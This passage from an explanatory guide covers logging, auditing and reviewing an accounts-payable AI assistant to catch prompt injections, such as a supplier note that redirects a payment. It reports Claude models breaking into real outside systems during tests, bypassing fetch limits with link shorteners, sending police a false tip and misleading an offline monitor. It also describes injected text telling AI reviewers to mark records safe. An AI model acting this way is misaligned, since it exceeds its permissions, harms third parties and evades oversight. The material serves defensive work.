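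Both defences use a language model to draw up the plan and help apply it during the task, so neither is a purely fixed rule. Progent's rate on action-open tasks rose to 21.4% when the agent ran on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. For the few actions that could cost the company serious money, the accounts team should write the limits itself, in ordinary code that runs immediately before the tool.

A rule that allows payments only to the account on file also fails if the file is wrong. If an employee reads the same false notice and updates the supplier's bank details, the assistant will pay the thief without breaking any rule. The phone call therefore has to come before anyone changes the record, whether a person or an agent read the notice first.

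## Logging what passes so that it can be reviewed later

Some hostile texts will get past every check. The company may not find out until a supplier asks why its invoice is still unpaid. Somebody then has to work out what the assistant read and what it did next, which requires a log of everything that entered the context.

The log has to include the results that no check flagged, because any missed attacks are among them. In the earlier example of 10,000 tool results, the detector missed 2 of the 10 injections, and both are among the 9,892 results it passed. If the application withholds whatever the detector flags, those two are the only injections that reached the model, and a log of flagged results alone would omit them. MCP's advice to log tool use isn't specific enough, because a list of tool names and times would follow it without recording the supplier's note.

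*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) made an early case for activity logs, which it defined as records of certain inputs and outputs of an agent. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan recommend that companies store by default the complete inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and parsing code, so that an investigator can work out how each one contributed to an incident.

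### A log record for the quiet note

Suppose `pay_invoice` still accepts a new account number, and the assistant has paid invoice 2041 into the attacker's account. The log might contain the following record, with invented values.

| Field | Value | What a reviewer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| `conversation_id` | c-5107 | which other texts were in the context |
| `request` | employee E-32: pay invoice 2041 if it falls due this week | whether the action matches what the employee asked for |
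| `source` | invoice server; `note` written by supplier S-118 | who could have written the text |
| `call` | `get_invoice(2041)` | whether the server returned the record the assistant wanted |
| `time` | 2026-12-08 09:14:07 UTC | whether the text arrived before the action |
| `original`, `sha256` | a storage location and a hash | what the server sent, and whether the stored copy has changed |
| `size` | 280 bytes received, 279 passed on, nothing cut | whether the assistant saw the whole result |
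| `schema` | version 7, passed | whether the format check ran, and under which rules |
| `detector` | name and version, completed | whether screening took place |
| `score`, `threshold` | 0.02, 0.60 | how close the detector came to flagging the text |
| `model_text` | the complete string, with its labels | exactly what the model read |
| `model` | name, version and settings | how to rerun the same step |
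| `next_actions` | `pay_invoice`, with the new account number, at 09:14:12 | what the assistant did afterwards |

The two sizes differ because the application wrote out the validated record again, which turned 1840.00 into 1840.0. That change is harmless, but others might not be, such as normalising, which could turn a disguised phrase into a plain one. The team therefore needs both the original and the version the model received.

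The `detector` field has to distinguish a low score from no score. If an application fails open and records a timeout as zero, unscreened text will look very safe.

The application can't fill in `next_actions` when the result arrives, but it can write a separate record for each action, with the same conversation ID, and join these to the result's record when somebody reads the log. This way it never has to edit an old record. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording a tool's state before and after the agent uses it, which for `pay_invoice` would include the account on file at the time.

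Every other route into the context needs the same kind of record. If the log leaves out tool descriptions, stored memories or error messages, an attack through one of them will appear only as an action with no visible cause.

### Tracing a payment to the text behind it

The reviewer starts from the payment and searches every `model_text` in conversation c-5107 for the account number. The number appears in the result from `get_invoice`, and the `source` field shows that the supplier wrote the note. If the number had appeared in a stored memory instead, the reviewer would follow the memory's saved source back to an earlier conversation. A search for other results from S-118 would show whether the same note had reached the assistant before.

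This case is easy because the team can search for the account number. An action such as forwarding the company's recent emails may contain no distinctive value to search for, and several texts in the context could have prompted it. In that case, the team can rerun the step many times, with and without each suspect text, and compare how often the action recurs. *CausalArmor* uses a similar influence test, but a team reviewing the event afterwards has time to run it thoroughly.

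In September 2026, Anthropic used reruns to study incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told to attack a simulated target, and a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. No prompt injection was involved. Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 was significantly less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer signs that the environment was real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

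A rerun needs the complete context, the same model version and, where possible, the same settings. Ezell and colleagues therefore also recommend change logs for the surrounding software. If the model is commercial, the provider may have withdrawn that model version.

The agent's written reasoning can also help, but a reviewer shouldn't assume it is a true account of why the agent acted. In July, Anthropic reported, based on what its models had written, that they appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After a fuller analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have made such strong claims.

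Without a log, an investigator can establish little about an flaw such as EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers demonstrated that a malicious email could make the assistant reveal private data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's or had recognised them and complied anyway. They write that the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning would help to answer this.

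### Searching old records and scanning them again

When somebody reports a new attack, the company will want to know whether it has already received it. Comparing hashes finds exact copies quickly, but changing a single character produces a different hash. Two invoices nearly always differ in their number or amount, so hashes of whole records would almost never match. The application should therefore also hash each free-text field separately. This will sometimes find the attack, because attackers reuse wordings, as Khodayari and colleagues found on the web.

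To find reworded copies, the reviewer has to search both the original and the normalised text for details that an attacker is less likely to change, such as an account number or a web address. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. A log that held only the short links would not contain the destination sites' names, so the application should also record the final address of every page it fetches.

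A search also needs a complete list of records. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The second search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

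An accounts team could copy this design on a small scale by running a pattern search over the whole log and having a judge model review the matches. It could also plant a few known attacks in a copy of the log to check that the search finds them.

Rescanning means running a newer detector on the stored text. Nobody is waiting for the result, so the team can use a judge model that would be too slow for live screening. A small classifier needs only modest compute. At the speed Meta reports, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model could rescan a million short results in about 26 hours on one processor. A rescan of that size will produce many false flags, so reviewers should begin with flagged results that preceded a payment or an outgoing message.

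Old records can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes running automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal tests. In tests that used Anthropic's own containment software, the monitors found several configuration mistakes that models had made use of, but no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden resources.

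### Estimating misses from a sample

Searches and rescans find only what somebody thought to look for, so employees have to read a random sample of unflagged results to estimate how many injections the detector has missed.

Suppose they read 500 and find no injections. If a share *p* of all unflagged results were injected, the chance of finding none in 500 would be (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

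(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006

If a sample of 500 results contains no injections, up to about 0.6% of all results, or 60 in every 10,000, could still be injected. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take a clean sample of about 30,000.

In the running example, suppose reviewers check a random sample of 500 of the 9,892 unflagged results and find no injections. They still could not rule out 59 misses among the 9,892. Since the detector caught 8 injections, its detection rate could be anywhere from 12% to 100%. A random sample is also a poor way to find rare attacks. If the unflagged results contained only 2 injections, a sample of 500 would have about a 10% chance of including either of them.

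The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every injection they read. They may miss some, especially texts like the quiet note, which they can verify only by calling the supplier. If they recognised only half, the bound would double to about 1.2%.

Reviewers can use their time better by reading more of the results that are likely to matter. The group sizes below are invented.

| Unflagged results | Number | Reviewed | Purpose |
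|---|---|---|---|
| Followed by a payment or an outgoing message | 400 | all | find the attacks that could have done harm |
| Others that scored just under the threshold | 100 | all | find out what a lower threshold would have caught |
| The rest | 9,392 | 500 at random | put an upper bound on the misses |

An injection usually has to trigger an action to do damage, so the first group should be reviewed in full. If reviewers find nothing in the random sample, up to 56 injections could remain among the rest, but none of those led directly to a payment or a message. Some could still have planted a false memory that takes effect later, so results that the assistant saved to memory belong in the first group too.

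By reviewing results that score just under the threshold, the team can see what it would gain and lose by moving the threshold. It is unlikely to find clever attacks there, because Biswas found that the attacks detectors miss usually score far lower.

The bound applies only to the group that reviewers sampled at random. Adding the other two groups would make the sample larger but not representative.

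### How late reviews find things

Anthropic keeps detailed transcripts and has its own models to read them, and its reviews still took months to find some serious incidents.

| What happened | When | When Anthropic found or disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January 2026 | found in August |
| The earliest of the first three break-ins | April 2026 | disclosed on 30 July |
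| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | found on 28 September |

None of these was a prompt injection, since no outsider had planted text to cause them. They are evidence about reviewing an agent's records afterwards, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed.

PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that a similar incident at OpenAI prompted the review that found the first three break-ins. The transcripts had been available before then. Staff found the fourth break-in only because they were assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation group.

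ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude submitted the false tip while generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. On a Philadelphia police site, it submitted a form saying it had seen somebody matching a description. Anthropic found this 72 days later and told the police nine days after that. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide detectives, so the police's spam filter limited the harm long before the review began.

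The October report describes other cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. Similar behavior might do more harm at a company whose agent moves money.

Reviewing a log cannot undo a payment. A bank may be able to recall a transfer if it is told quickly, but a thief can empty the account within hours. The accounts team should therefore review any payment to a new account on the day the assistant makes it, or hold the payment until an employee has checked it. Monthly sampling is for measuring how well the detector works. Anthropic now also checks the most dangerous actions before they run. When a model tries to escape a test environment, a classifier blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

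### Secrets and personal data

A complete log collects copies of everything the assistant has read, such as customers' emails, bank details and any passwords people pasted into messages. A thief who wants the company's data may find it easier to steal the log than to attack the assistant.

The application should never log its own passwords and access keys, because reviewers don't need them. Account numbers are harder to handle, because a redaction tool would probably delete the number in the quiet note, and then nobody could match the note to the payment. One solution is to replace each number in the searchable log with a keyed hash, a fingerprint that depends on a secret key. The same number always gives the same fingerprint, so reviewers can still match records. An ordinary hash would be weaker, because a thief could hash likely account numbers until one matched.

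The originals can stay in encrypted storage that only a few people can open. Ezell and colleagues similarly suggest that incident reports contain redacted logs while the company keeps fuller ones for investigators.

### How long to keep the log

Deleting logs early protects personal data but can destroy evidence of problems that are discovered late. As of 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its rules. A 30-day limit would have deleted the record of a false tip like the one in Philadelphia six weeks before anyone looked for it. Even a six-month limit would have been too short for the January break-in.

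Ezell and colleagues propose keeping logs longer for activities where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as financial decisions and online purchases. The accounts team might keep the texts behind payments and outgoing emails for a year or more, and delete the rest after a few months. It needs its own copies because some providers agree to store nothing for certain customers, and would then have no transcript to hand over after an attack.

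### Logs that an agent or attacker can change

An agent that can run commands or edit files might be able to delete its own records, and an attacker could inject an instruction to do so. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, but an attacker would have a motive to hide the attack. The application should write the log through an account that the agent can't use, to storage that accepts new records but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

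Chaining the hashes makes tampering visible. Each record's hash covers both its own content and the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(record *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

If somebody edits record 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the one built into record 41. Somebody with full control of the storage could recalculate the whole chain, so the team should copy the latest hash to a separate system every day.

If the log is made of plain lines, a supplier could also add a fake record by putting a line break in an invoice note, followed by text that looks like a log entry. Writing each record as JSON prevents this, because the software stores the line break as an escaped character inside the `note` value. The program that displays the log should show outside text as plain text, so that a note can't load images or run code on the reviewer's screen.

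The company's own staff can also cause gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging. No one reviewed the flagged traffic, and finding it later meant going back to the raw transcripts. The same mistake would be easy to make with an injection detector, so turning off blocking to stop false alarms should not also turn off logging.

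### AI reviewers can be misled

If a team uses a model to review its log, that model will also read any hostile text the log contains. An injected note might contain an instruction to mark the record as safe, or a claim that an auditor has already confirmed the new bank details.

Anthropic found something similar, though without an injection. It tested whether its new offline monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, would have caught the first three break-ins. They would have missed the one by Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

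When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each tool result on its own, they were much more likely to read it as evidence of a real system than the model had been during the incident. This suggests that an AI reviewer should judge a tool result before it sees what the agent wrote about it. The reviewer would still be exposed to any instructions in the result itself. The application can limit the damage by giving the reviewer no tools and accepting only a verdict from a fixed list, such as "suspicious" or "not suspicious".

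### What OpenTelemetry records by default

Many companies already use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Each operation, such as a tool call, is stored in a record called a span. By default, spans leave out the text, so they are not enough as the log.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording a tool's name and the ID of each call. The inputs and the result are opt-in, under `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result`, and both carry a warning about sensitive information. The conventions give three options for a model's instructions, inputs and outputs:

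- record none of them, which is the default
- put them in the spans, which suits testing and other settings where volume and privacy are manageable
- store them elsewhere and put only a reference in the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for live systems with sensitive or bulky data

The accounts assistant should keep the text in external storage, which allows tighter access controls on the text than on the timings. Developers can add a function that uploads the text, and it should run even for spans that the monitoring system doesn't keep. Monitoring systems often save only a sample of their spans, and a 10% sample would lose nine out of ten injections that screening missed.

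The conventions need additions before they can support the uses above. The result field covers only successful calls. For a failed call, `error.type` holds a category such as a timeout, so the team has to record the error's text separately. The tool-call fields also don't include a schema verdict or a detector's score. The AI conventions were still marked as in development in this version. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* now directs readers to a separate repository, where a developer should check the current field names.

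### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk. The EU has postponed the logging requirement until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products such as machinery and medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

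An assistant that pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but software that screens CVs usually is. Companies that use such software will have to log its operation, and hidden text in CVs is a practical reason to start before the deadline.

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless data protection law sets a different minimum. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance notes, lists the same six months for organisations that use a high-risk system, under Article 26(6). A six-month minimum would not have guaranteed that a record from January still existed in August.

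The Act doesn't prescribe a record like the one for invoice 2041, and lawyers and researchers can disagree about how much detail it requires. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to check what. When an employee approves a payment to a new account, the log should therefore record who approved it, what the approval screen displayed and whether anyone phoned the supplier.
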